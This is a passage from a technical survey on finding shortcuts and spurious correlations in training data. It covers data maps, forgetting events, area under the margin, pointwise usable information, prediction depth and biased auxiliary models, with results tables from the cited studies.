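Compared with the average of the three simpler sources, UNMASK's features made the model more accurate on non-toxic comments but less accurate on toxic ones for all eight identity groups. According to Ravuru and Srivastava, the repair weakened the link between identity and toxicity more with UNMASK's features, so the model wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more abuse. Average accuracy over the 16 groups differed by less than 0.6 points between the sources. Worst-group accuracy after a repair therefore depends on the repair method as well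 as the features, so it is an unreliable way to rank detectors.

On HANS, the same repair method scored 63.8% with UNMASK and about 60.5% with each of the simpler sources. But the simpler sources had one training run each, and UNMASK's three runs had a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

### What the search can miss

UNMASK can find only patterns that can be written as short expressions, so it misses patterns such as a topic, a style or a kind of reasoning. An empty result is therefore hard to interpret. In one part of RewardBench 2, a set of preference data, none of the 95 candidates survived, and Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether the data had no surface cues or only cues that their expressions could not capture. A sparse autoencoder may capture some of these patterns, but only if it has learned a matching feature, which depends on its training data.

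The search is also limited by the kinds of features the proposing model tends to suggest. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the discovery stage with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of GPT-4o. Nine of the original ten features appeared among its candidates, and a language model judged that eight features in the new top ten matched features in the original. The new top ten lacked two of the patterns that combine conditions on both sentences, a kind that a word scan can't find.

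The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks because both received the same prompt, which mentions word overlap and length ratios as examples of what an expression may check. Their training data also probably included papers about MultiNLI's artifacts. A better test would be to plant an unfamiliar pattern in a dataset and see whether the system finds it. Jiang and colleagues tested their method this way, adding ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder method recovered the planted correlations, while a language model given the texts directly found them in only some orderings of the data.

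## Data maps

Training dynamics can point to shortcuts that nobody has thought to look for, because a model should quickly learn any example it can solve with a shortcut. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the data map, the best-known tool based on training dynamics. A data map plots each training example by the mean and variability of the probability that the model gave the correct label during training.

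### Confidence and variability

A data map takes one training run. After each epoch, or full pass through the training data, the researcher records the probability that the model gives each example's correct label. If pₑ is that probability after epoch e, and there are E epochs, the example's confidence is the mean

μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ

and its variability is the standard deviation

σ = √[ (1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)² ].

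Here are three examples over four epochs:

| Probability of the correct label | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Easy |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Hard |

For the second example, the distances from the mean are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Their squares average 0.065, and the square root of that is about 0.25.

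A data map plots confidence on the vertical axis and variability on the horizontal axis. Easy examples lie at the top left, hard ones at the bottom left, and ambiguous ones on the right. Most examples in SNLI are easy. "Ambiguous" means only that the model's predictions varied, and a person may find the example clear.

The regions have no natural borders. Researchers usually label the third of the examples with the highest variability as ambiguous and the third with the lowest confidence as hard. A third of every dataset is therefore ambiguous, and an example can be both ambiguous and hard. Part of the map's shape follows from the fact that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. An example with confidence μ can have a variability of at most √(μ(1 − μ)), which is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.22 at a confidence of 0.95, so the points form a curve that bulges to the right.

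Variability also does not depend on the order of the probabilities. An example whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.8 and 0.95 has a confidence of 0.56 and a variability of 0.33, higher than the example that went back and forth. The ambiguous region therefore includes examples that the model learned late.

### Training on one region at a time

Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped WinoGrande, SNLI and two other datasets with a large version of RoBERTa. They then trained the same model from scratch on a third of each dataset, chosen from one region. They tested it on held-out examples from the same dataset and on an outside test that came from a different source. The outside test for WinoGrande was the older Winograd Schema Challenge, and for SNLI it was a set of handwritten diagnostic sentence pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent:

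| Training data | WinoGrande | Winograd (outside) | SNLI | Diagnostics (outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 | 86.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 | 91.3 | 60.4 |
| Hard third | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 62.0 |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 | 92.2 | 63.5 |

On both outside tests, training on the ambiguous third gave better results than training on the whole dataset. On WinoGrande, it also beat training on thirds chosen by AFLite or by forgetting events, which are the times a model gets an example wrong after getting it right. The highest-confidence third did worse than a random third, with 69.4% on WinoGrande and 83.9% on the outside test.

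Some of these gains are small. The 1.6-point gain on the Winograd problems is about seven more correct answers out of 424. The SNLI figures are the best of three runs, not averages. The result for QNLI, where a model must decide whether a sentence answers a question, is more reliable. Accuracy on an outside test with added distracting sentences rose from 81.7% to 83.9%, or about 117 more correct answers out of 5,324.

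When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less, it did no better than chance, even after they restarted training with different random seeds. Random subsets of similar size worked until they shrank to 1%. The model did learn when a tenth of the ambiguous 17% was replaced with easy examples. It then beat a model trained on a random subset when tested on WinoGrande, but not on the outside test. So easy examples, whether or not they contain artifacts, seem to help a model start learning.

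### Artifacts among ambiguous examples

Gardner and colleagues connected the map to artifacts by running their z-test on the ambiguous examples in SNLI. They first discarded some of these examples to balance the three labels. Far fewer words crossed the significance threshold in the remaining examples than in a random sample of the same size, 24% of the training data. The reduction included both rare words with a strong skew toward one label and common words with a slight skew.

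A likely explanation is that the model learns a shortcut early. An example is shortcut-aligned if its label agrees with the shortcut's prediction, and shortcut-conflicting if its label conflicts with it. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it gives the labels of aligned examples a high and steady probability, but it learns conflicting examples late or never. Suppose a word occurs in 800 contradictions and 200 other hypotheses, and that 15% of these contradictions and half of the others are ambiguous. The ambiguous region then has 120 contradictions and 100 other hypotheses with the word, so the share of the word's occurrences that are contradictions falls from 80% to 55%. The word's z falls to 6.7, compared with 14.7 for a random sample with the same 220 occurrences.

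A second possibility is that the ambiguous region contains fewer occurrences of the skewed words, which would give the test less power. Equal sample sizes don't rule this out, because they fix the number of examples, not how often each word occurs. Gardner and colleagues raise a related concern that filtering out biased examples could remove nearly every occurrence of a word like "nobody", which almost always has the same label.

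### Why the easy region is not a list of shortcuts

If artifacts are rarer among ambiguous examples, they must be more common elsewhere on the map, and the easy region is the obvious place to look. But a model can also find an example easy because its content makes the correct label obvious. Swayamdipta and colleagues list an easy SNLI pair with a caption about four musicians playing on the street and the hypothesis "a kid in a car goes through a drive thru". A model that has learned the task should quickly label this pair a contradiction, because the two scenes have nothing in common. Swayamdipta and colleagues also compared the map with the labels that several people had given SNLI's development examples, and found that people mostly agreed on the examples with high model confidence.

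Many easy examples probably contain cues, since RoBERTa can often label an SNLI pair correctly from the hypothesis alone. However, an example that contains a cue can also have an obvious answer. One easy WinoGrande problem says that a man chose to buy roses instead of carnations because they were more beautiful, and asks which flowers "they" were. The example would be in the same place on the map whether a model used the meaning or matched "chose" with "beautiful", a cue much like the sentiment pattern that AFLite removed.

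Fazla and Hashemi (2026) give a theoretical reason for this in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. In their simplified model of training, a share α of the examples is shortcut-aligned, and the shortcut and the core feature have strengths βₛ and β_c. They prove that if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c,

there is an early period in which the expected loss is below log 2 for every aligned example and above log 2 for every conflicting one. A loss of log 2 corresponds to a probability of one half, so the model at first leans towards the correct label on aligned examples and away from it on conflicting ones, however clear the core feature is. If 95% of the examples are aligned, the shortcut only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature for this to happen. At 60%, it has to be more than five times as strong.

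They conclude that the shortcut dominates any score that only increases with an example's loss. The argument also applies to confidence, which only decreases as loss increases, but not to variability, so it covers only one axis of the map. In Waterbirds, they recorded a model's responses to landbirds on land and found that the response to the background alone settled much sooner than the response to the bird alone. A landbird on land could therefore look easy even if the bird itself is hard to recognise. They propose training two models in turn, the first biased towards the shortcut, and scoring the difficulty of the shortcut and the core feature separately.

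A map is more informative when researchers already have a feature to sort the points by. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) mapped medical test images and found that three cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, stood out for their low mean probability. The map also separated images from two scanners. The same separation appeared among the more numerous patients without the condition, which is stronger evidence than three cases alone. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) also makes limited use of data maps, taking "hints" from them about whether a model relies on spurious correlations, and pairs them with edited examples that can test for that reliance.

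### Wrong labels in the hard region

The hard region might be a better place to look, since it should contain examples that conflict with the shortcut. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) offers some support. It found that 10,000 examples that a weak model got confidently wrong lay in the hard region of that model's map, while those it got confidently right lay in the easy region.

The hard region also contains many labelling errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels, retrained RoBERTa, and fitted a simple classifier to identify the flipped examples from RoBERTa's confidence in their labels. They then applied the classifier to SNLI, where it flagged about 15,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels, and judged 76% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the others.

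Labelling errors can look like shortcut-conflicting examples, because a cue that usually points to the true label will usually conflict with a wrong one. Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, list some mislabelled pairs from SNLI. One pairs a caption describing a man who is standing with the hypothesis "Nobody is standing", and is labelled neutral. Another pairs a caption about dogs playing in the snow with "Two dogs are outside", and is labelled contradiction. An auditor who searched for examples whose labels conflict with the cues "nobody" or "outside" would find both, but would have to read them to see that the labels are wrong.

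In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) tested how useful the hard region is for finding shortcut-conflicting examples. They removed the hardest examples from the training set and measured how much accuracy fell on the hardest test examples. They then did the same with two other ways of finding shortcut-conflicting examples. One used a model that sees only part of the input, and the other grouped similar examples and picked out those whose label was unusual for their group. Across four datasets, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by an average of 8.4 points with the data map, 16.2 with the partial-input model and 32.5 with the groups.

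One would expect the smaller fall if many hard examples are hard because of wrong labels, which a model can't learn to predict from other examples. But the comparison is imperfect because each method also chose its own test examples.

Reif and Schwartz also tested whether selecting ambiguous examples helps after the conflicting ones are removed. They removed the examples with unusual labels from MultiNLI and trained on the most ambiguous third of the rest. Accuracy on the corresponding test examples was 51.4%, compared with 50.5% without the selection and 71.9% after training on all of MultiNLI. Selecting ambiguous examples can increase the share of conflicting examples only if the dataset still contains some.

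### How the map depends on the model

Maps of the same dataset are fairly stable when only the random seed changes. For WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that both measures had an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs. *FTFT* (Du, Gatt and Nguyen, 2023) found that the ambiguous examples identified in MultiNLI overlapped nearly as much between different sizes of DeBERTaV3 as between different runs of one size.

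A much weaker model gives a misleading map. Du and colleagues used several models to choose the most ambiguous third of MultiNLI, then trained the large version of DeBERTaV3 on each selection. The outside test was the first round of AdversarialNLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool models. The table gives some of the results, in percent:

| Model that made the map | Its own accuracy on MultiNLI | DeBERTaV3 on MultiNLI | DeBERTaV3 on AdversarialNLI |
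|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained on all data) | – | 91.2 | 59.9 |
| DeBERTaV3, large | 91.2 | 90.9 | 59.0 |
| BERT, large | 86.3 | 89.4 | 62.0 |
| ELECTRA, small | 82.1 | 90.8 | 50.7 |
| TinyBERT | 67.3 | 89.3 | 42.5 |

The weakest models put the wrong examples in the ambiguous region. TinyBERT never learned the difficult examples, so the probability it gave their correct labels stayed low and steady, and they counted as hard. It took several epochs to learn the simple ones, which gave them high variability. A stronger model learned the simple examples within the first epoch and the difficult ones later, so the difficult ones became the ambiguous region. Accuracy on MultiNLI's own examples hardly changed, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the bad selection.

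When DeBERTaV3 was used both to build the map and for the final training, the ambiguous third gave no clear gain over the full dataset. The original results, which used RoBERTa for both steps, were more encouraging.

Results from training on the hard region also vary between models. Bishnu and Gondoputro repeated the SNLI experiment with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of RoBERTa. Training on the third of the data that was most ambiguous for this model gave 88.9% accuracy on the SNLI test set, close to the 89.8% from all the data, but training on its hard third gave only 58.6%. The hard third for RoBERTa-large had given 91.8%.

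### Data maps and large language models

Most tests of data maps on large language models have not examined whether a map's regions separate shortcut-aligned from shortcut-conflicting examples. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) mapped datasets written by people and by language models. They used several models, including an adapted version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On film-review sentences, most examples had similar positions on the Llama and RoBERTa maps. But for sentences written by a language model, the type of model used to make the map had more effect on which examples were easy.

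Most of the model-written datasets for sentiment and emotion were also easier to learn than the human-written ones. They may contain stronger cues, or their sentences may be simpler and clearer, and the map can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking the language models to write ambiguous examples had no consistent effect on the maps. Lago and colleagues found that training on only the highest-confidence examples worked well for human-written data but generally poorly for model-written data. The result for human-written data differs from the one for WinoGrande, where training on the high-confidence third worked worse than training on a random third.

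A chatbot produces text rather than a single label, so the map needs a different measure. *Dynamic Skill Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the mean and variance of each example's loss across epochs. It then has GPT-4 write more examples like the hard ones and combine easy ones into harder problems. If the easy examples share an artifact, the combined problems could contain it too.

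*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) argues that measures of data quality will often miss harmful examples when a model is trained on reasoning problems. An example can have a correct label and quickly lower the training loss, but teach the model what to answer without teaching it how to reason. On a data map, such an example would probably be in the easy region, next to examples that teach sound reasoning. The method therefore checks whether the parameter update from each example comes mainly from the final answer or from the reasoning steps before it.

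## Other per-example signals from training

A data map reduces each example's training record to two numbers. Research on shortcuts also uses four scores for individual examples that were developed for other purposes. Researchers first used forgetting events to find examples a model could do without, the area under the margin to find wrong labels, pointwise usable information to measure how hard a dataset was, and prediction depth to measure how many layers of a network a prediction needed.

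### Forgetting events

A forgetting event occurs when a network classifies a training example correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next. An example whose successive results are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right has two forgetting events. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted these events in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* to see whether networks forget parts of a single task, much as they forget an old task while learning a new one. They checked each example only when it came up in training, which misses some events but requires only one training run.

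An example is unforgettable if the model learns it and never gets it wrong again. The share of such examples varies widely between image datasets, and so does the share that Toneva and colleagues could remove, starting with the least forgotten, without lowering test accuracy:

| Dataset | Never forgotten in any of five runs | Removable |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 91.7% | 80% |
| MNIST with the pixels rearranged | 75.3% | 50% |
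| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) | 31.3% | 30% |

Removing random examples from CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy quickly. The most forgotten examples include many labelling errors. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels at random, the changed examples were among the most forgotten, and none was unforgettable.

In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) used the count to look for examples that conflict with shortcuts. They trained a simple model that ignores word order on MultiNLI and collected the 63,390 of 392,703 examples that it forgot at least once or never learned. In the full training set, 31.5% of contradictions contain one of six words such as "not" and "never", compared with 10.4% of other examples. Among the forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%. If a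 third of each set are contradictions, then contradictions make up 60% of the examples with such a word in the full set but 30% in the forgettable set, slightly below chance. The forgettable examples are therefore close to balanced for this cue, and many of them must conflict with it.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT twice, first on all the data and then on the forgettable examples alone. They did the same with QQP, a dataset of question pairs in which a model must spot paraphrases. They tested the QQP models on PAWS, a separate dataset of pairs that share many words but are often not paraphrases.

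| Training | MultiNLI | HANS (outside) | QQP | PAWS (outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 84.4% | 62.9% | 90.9% | 34.5% |
| All data, then forgettable examples | 83.1% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 48.8% |

A second round of training on 63,390 random MultiNLI examples gave only 63.6% on HANS, so the gain comes from the choice of examples. The order of training also matters. BERT trained only on its own 17,748 forgettable examples scored 49.6% on MultiNLI, compared with 74.7% for a random set of the same size. Training on small ambiguous subsets of WinoGrande had failed similarly.

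On the part of MultiNLI that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, the method helped only when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues took the forgettable examples from a model given only the hypothesis, which raised accuracy from 76.5% to 78.0%. The shortcut that the forgetting count exposes therefore depends on the model used to compute it.

### Area under the margin

A large network can memorise a wrong label, so its final predictions won't reveal the error. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, therefore average over training. At each epoch t, the margin is the network's raw score z for the assigned label y minus its highest score for any other label. The area under the margin (AUM) is the mean over T epochs:

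AUM = (1/T) Σ [z_y − max z_i], where i ranges over the labels other than y.

Take two pictures labelled "dog", one of an uncommon breed and one of a bird. Their margins over four epochs might be:

| Picture | Margins | AUM |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon dog | −1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.25 |
| Bird labelled "dog" | −3, −2, −1, 1 | −1.25 |

The network eventually labels both pictures "dog", but for most of training the correctly labelled birds in the training set push its prediction for the second picture towards "bird".

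Correctly labelled examples can have a negative AUM, so zero is not a reliable cut-off. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled pictures had a negative AUM when 40% of the labels were wrong. Pleiss and colleagues find a cut-off by adding a fake class. With N examples and c real classes, they move N/(c + 1) random examples into the fake class, or about 4,090 for 45,000 pictures and ten classes. These examples are certain to have the wrong label, and the network can learn them only by memorising them. The cut-off is the 99th percentile of their AUMs, and any other example at or below it counts as mislabelled. A second run puts different examples in the fake class, so that those used in the first can be checked too. Each run stops about halfway, so the two together take roughly as much computation as one normal run.

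On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, removing the flagged images cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% from training on only the correctly labelled images. The wrong labels in this experiment were random, which makes them easier to detect than systematic mistakes shared by many similar examples.

### Pointwise usable information

Encrypting a text removes none of its information about the label, but it makes the information useless to an ordinary model. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure only the information that a given type of model can use, so that they can compare the difficulty of datasets and of single examples. This takes two fine-tuned models: g′, which sees the input x, and g, which sees an empty input ∅ and learns only how common each label is. For a held-out example with label y, pointwise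 usable information is

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

PVI has the same form as PMI, but uses a model's probability for the label given the whole input instead of the label's frequency given one word. With three balanced labels, a probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a PVI of log₂(0.9 × 3), or 1.43 bits. A probability of 0.1 gives −1.74 bits. Like the other scores, PVI is low for some mislabelled examples. One of the lowest-scoring examples in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, is "Cynthia chewed", which CoLA labels as ungrammatical.

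To find out which parts of the input are useful, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on altered versions of SNLI and averaged PVI for each label. The values are in bits:

| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Words found in both sentences | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
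| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Word order contributes little, and the hypothesis alone provides about half of the usable information. In a hate-speech dataset, 50 potentially offensive words provide 0.490 of the 0.724 bits of usable information, or about two thirds.

Every row of the table requires another fine-tuned model, so this approach is too expensive for testing each word in a vocabulary. Instead, Ethayarajh and colleagues keep g′ as it is, delete a word t from every example that contains it and has a given label, and average the loss of information:

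mean of [log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g′[x without t](y)].

In CoLA, the top words for ungrammatical sentences are "book" (2.74 bits), "is" (2.66) and "was" (2.31). Deleting "book" divides the probability of the correct label by about 6.7 on average. Grammatical sentences have no comparable cue, since their top word, "will", scores only 0.27 bits. In SNLI, many of the top words match those that Gururangan and colleagues found by counting.

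This scan comes closer to measuring reliance than a word count does, because it changes the feature and records the model's response. But a deletion can change the correct label. Deleting one "is" from "She is is tired" repairs the sentence, so a model that classifies grammaticality correctly should change its answer. The scan can also miss cues that occur together. If a hypothesis contains both "nobody" and "sleeping", the model's confidence may stay high after either one is deleted, so neither word gets a high score.

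### Prediction depth

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) uses prediction depth to estimate how much of a network's processing an example needs. At each layer, the method finds the 30 training examples whose outputs are most similar to the example's and takes their most common label as a guess. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this guess always agrees with the network's final answer. If the guesses from the input (layer 0) to layer 5 are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog, and the network's answer is "dog", the depth is 3. The method needs one trained network and a nearest-neighbour search at every layer.

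Baldock and colleagues found that networks learn examples with a low prediction depth earlier in training and classify them more accurately. Confusing and mislabelled images tend to have a high prediction depth.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used prediction depth to test when a spurious feature does harm. They stacked two pictures on top of each other, such as a digit above an item of clothing. Both halves predicted the label perfectly in training, but the bottom half was the core feature. After training, they blanked out the top half and measured accuracy again. Two labels were possible, so guessing gives 50%. The numbers in brackets are the mean prediction depths of the picture sets, measured separately:

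| Top half (spurious) | Bottom half (core) | Accuracy with the top half blank |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 99.50% |
| Japanese characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

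The network hardly used the spurious half when it was harder than the core half, and relied on it almost entirely when it was clearly easier. In the last row, the two halves were close in difficulty, and Murali and colleagues found that the feature the network learned varied with the random seed. That row is an average over four runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With both halves visible, accuracy on held-out pictures was about 99% or higher in all six cases.

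The experiment is good evidence that a feature's perfect correlation with the label doesn't always make a model rely on it. However, the experiment requires separate pictures of the two features, which an auditor of a real dataset doesn't have. For real data, Murali and colleagues plot the number of examples at each prediction depth and treat a peak in the early layers as a warning. They then use a heat map to see which part of the image those layers respond to.

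They tried this on chest X-rays with a network trained to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a visible drain predicts the diagnosis. Peaks at layers 4 and 40 appeared after the first epoch, and the heat maps highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects. The network ranked a random patient with the condition above a random healthy one 94% of the time if the patient with the condition had a drain, and 74% of the time if not. Some of that gap may have other causes, since patients with drains may differ in how visible the collapse is.

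An early peak in prediction depth is suspicious only if the task should be hard. Murali and colleagues could treat it as a warning because radiologists find a collapsed lung difficult to spot. MNIST digits are easy to classify, so they have a low prediction depth even without a shortcut.

### When the shortcut dominates the score

The main objection to scores based on a model's loss comes from Fazla and Hashemi, whose condition βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c compares the strength of the shortcut, βₛ, with that of the core feature, β_c. The factor 2α − 1 arises because, in their model, each training example pushes the network's output for similar examples towards its own label. Examples with the same core feature have the same label, so they all push in the same direction, and the core part of the output grows at a rate of β_c/2. Among examples with the same shortcut, a share α push towards the label that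 the shortcut predicts, and 1 − α push the other way. The net push is α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, so the shortcut part grows at a rate of βₛ(2α − 1)/2.

The margin of a shortcut-aligned example initially changes at the sum of the two rates, while for a conflicting example the shortcut's rate is subtracted from the other. With β_c = 1, βₛ = 2 and α = 0.95, the shortcut's rate is 0.9 and the other is 0.5. The aligned example's margin therefore starts growing at a rate of 1.4, while the conflicting example's margin starts shrinking at a rate of 0.4, so its loss rises at first.

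The setting is highly idealized, with an extremely wide network, two labels, and separate sets of parameters for the shortcut and the core feature. The proof covers only an initial period of unspecified length, whereas AUM averages over many epochs. In the basic version, both features are equally strong in every example, so it can't show that a score overlooks differences between clear and unclear birds. Fazla and Hashemi therefore add a version in which the strengths vary. There, a conflicting example can improve from the start if its core feature is clear enough, so the shortcut's dominance is a matter of degree.

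The argument applies most directly to AUM and other averages of loss or margin. It also applies to PVI if the shortcut still dominates at the end of training, because PVI falls as the final loss rises. Forgetting events and prediction depth are not simple functions of the loss, so the theorem doesn't cover them. However, experiments by Yaghoobzadeh et al. and Murali et al. suggest that shortcuts strongly affect both.

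EL2N scores an example's difficulty by measuring how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. Fazla and Hashemi computed it on Waterbirds with and without the backgrounds, and the scores changed substantially. An ordinary-looking bird could get a higher difficulty score than an unusual one solely because of its background.

Their two-model remedy works as follows:

1. Train a first model and, after every epoch, give each example the weight exp(−loss / median loss). An example with no loss has a weight of 1, one with the median loss 0.37, and one with three times the median 0.05. The model therefore concentrates on what it finds easy, which is usually the shortcut.
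2. Freeze the first model and train a second one with the logarithm of the first model's probabilities added to its output. Where the first model is already right, the second has little left to learn.
3. Average each model's loss on every example over its own training. The first average measures the difficulty of the shortcut, and the second measures that of the core feature.

An unusual landbird on land should then have a low shortcut score and a high core score. As a check, Fazla and Hashemi compared the core scores with scores from a model trained on the birds alone. For the 100 birds with the highest core scores, the cosine similarity was 0.918. This is weaker support than it looks, because average losses are never negative, and lists of nonnegative numbers can have a high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. For example, two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and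 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

Training results give a better test. Fazla and Hashemi used the scores to pick 10% of each training set, taking examples with a high shortcut score first and filling any remaining places according to the core score. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of ordinary models trained on different selections, in percent:

| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
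|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Lowest EL2N, 10% | 39.9 | 0.0 | 53.5 | 35.6 |
| Highest EL2N, 10% | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Two scores, 10% | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.0% with all the data to 92.8% with the two-score selection. The single score also did well there, since training on the tenth of examples with the highest EL2N scores beat training on all of them. A score dominated by the background helps find birds on the wrong background. But the same rule did worse than random selection on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B.

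*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025), a broader comparison, tested five scores and five ways of selecting examples on ten datasets, and also found that no single rule is safe. The bias of the selected subset depended on the score, the selection rule and its size. Subsets that gave similar average accuracy could differ greatly in worst-group accuracy.

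### The examples that create reliance

The examples most responsible for a model's reliance on a shortcut may not look hard. Fazla and Hashemi report that *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) showed that a few examples with a simple shortcut and a difficult core feature can be enough to make a model rely mainly on the shortcut. Removing a small fraction of the examples with the shortcut, particularly those with difficult core features, substantially improved worst-group accuracy.

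In Waterbirds, such an example would be a hard-to-recognise landbird on land, and a search for high losses would miss it. Mulchandani and Kim had labels for the shortcut, but these aren't available in a search for unknown shortcuts. Fazla and Hashemi try to find these examples without such labels, using their second score.

Once a network has trained on examples that contain a spurious pattern, removing them may not undo their effect. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) trained networks on data in which only a few examples contained such a pattern. Training for another 70 epochs without those examples left the networks' response to the pattern largely unchanged on all three datasets. Estimating and subtracting the examples' influence on the network worked no better.

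### Mislabelled, rare and shortcut-conflicting examples

An example can be hard because it is mislabelled, rare or in conflict with a shortcut, and each case calls for a different response. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" should be relabelled. An unusual species of waterbird on water should stay in the dataset. An ordinary waterbird on land should also stay, and may deserve extra weight because it goes against the correlation between background and label.

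AUM should be able to separate many rare examples from mislabelled ones. Other examples do little to help the model learn an unusual waterbird, but they don't consistently push its prediction towards one label other than the assigned one. If a landbird is mislabelled as a waterbird, all the other landbirds push its prediction towards "landbird". They do the same to a waterbird on land if the model classifies by background, so both would have a low AUM. The two should separate later in training, but only if the model learns to recognise the bird.

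Baldock and colleagues compare an example's prediction depth when it is in the training set and when it is held out. They use this comparison to distinguish types of difficult examples, including those that look mislabelled. But a correctly labelled photo of a waterbird on land could also look mislabelled by this measure if the network has learned to predict the label from the background.

The confusion gets worse as the shortcut gets stronger. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 birds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures, and 2% of the labels are wrong at random. Of the 500 birds on the wrong background, 490 have the correct label. Another 190 birds are on the right background but have the wrong label, so their labels conflict with the background too. Label errors make up 190 of these 680 conflicting examples, or 28%. If the background matches in 99% of the pictures, label errors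 make up 198 of 296 conflicting examples, or 67%. Deleting all 296 as suspected errors would also remove 98 correctly labelled birds, and the background would predict every remaining label.

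## Deliberately weak models that expose shortcuts

In the two-score method of Fazla and Hashemi, the first model concentrates on easy examples so that it learns mainly the shortcut. Several older methods share this idea. If a model can learn only easy patterns, and the shortcut is the easiest one, the model will be right on shortcut-aligned examples and wrong on shortcut-conflicting ones. Researchers can then use its errors to find the conflicting examples without first identifying the shortcut. A model deliberately made weak or narrow for this purpose is called a biased auxiliary model.

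On Waterbirds, a model that had learned only to tell water backgrounds from land backgrounds would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. An auditor reviewing those errors would soon notice the pattern in the backgrounds. Most of these methods were designed to correct models' reliance on shortcuts, though, so their papers usually report the accuracy of a second model trained with extra weight on the flagged examples.

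### Ways to weaken a model

The most direct way to build a deliberately weak model is to restrict its input to a suspected cue. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) did this for visual question answering, reading comprehension and natural language inference, according to *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). He, Zha and Wang (2019) trained an inference model only on features already known to be related to bias. The hypothesis-only models used to build SNLI-hard are also of this type. The errors of such models are easy to interpret, but the method can find only cues that somebody already suspects.

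The other ways to weaken a model assume only that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) limited the weak model's training data. A model can learn a cue that holds in 95% of examples from a small sample, but it needs far more data to learn how the meanings of two sentences relate. *Learning from others' mistakes* used a small model, which has less capacity for complex patterns. The two best-known methods instead stop training early or change the loss.

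### Stopping early: Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use an ordinary model as the weak one:

1. Train a model on the whole training set for a limited number of epochs, T.
2. Collect the error set E, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
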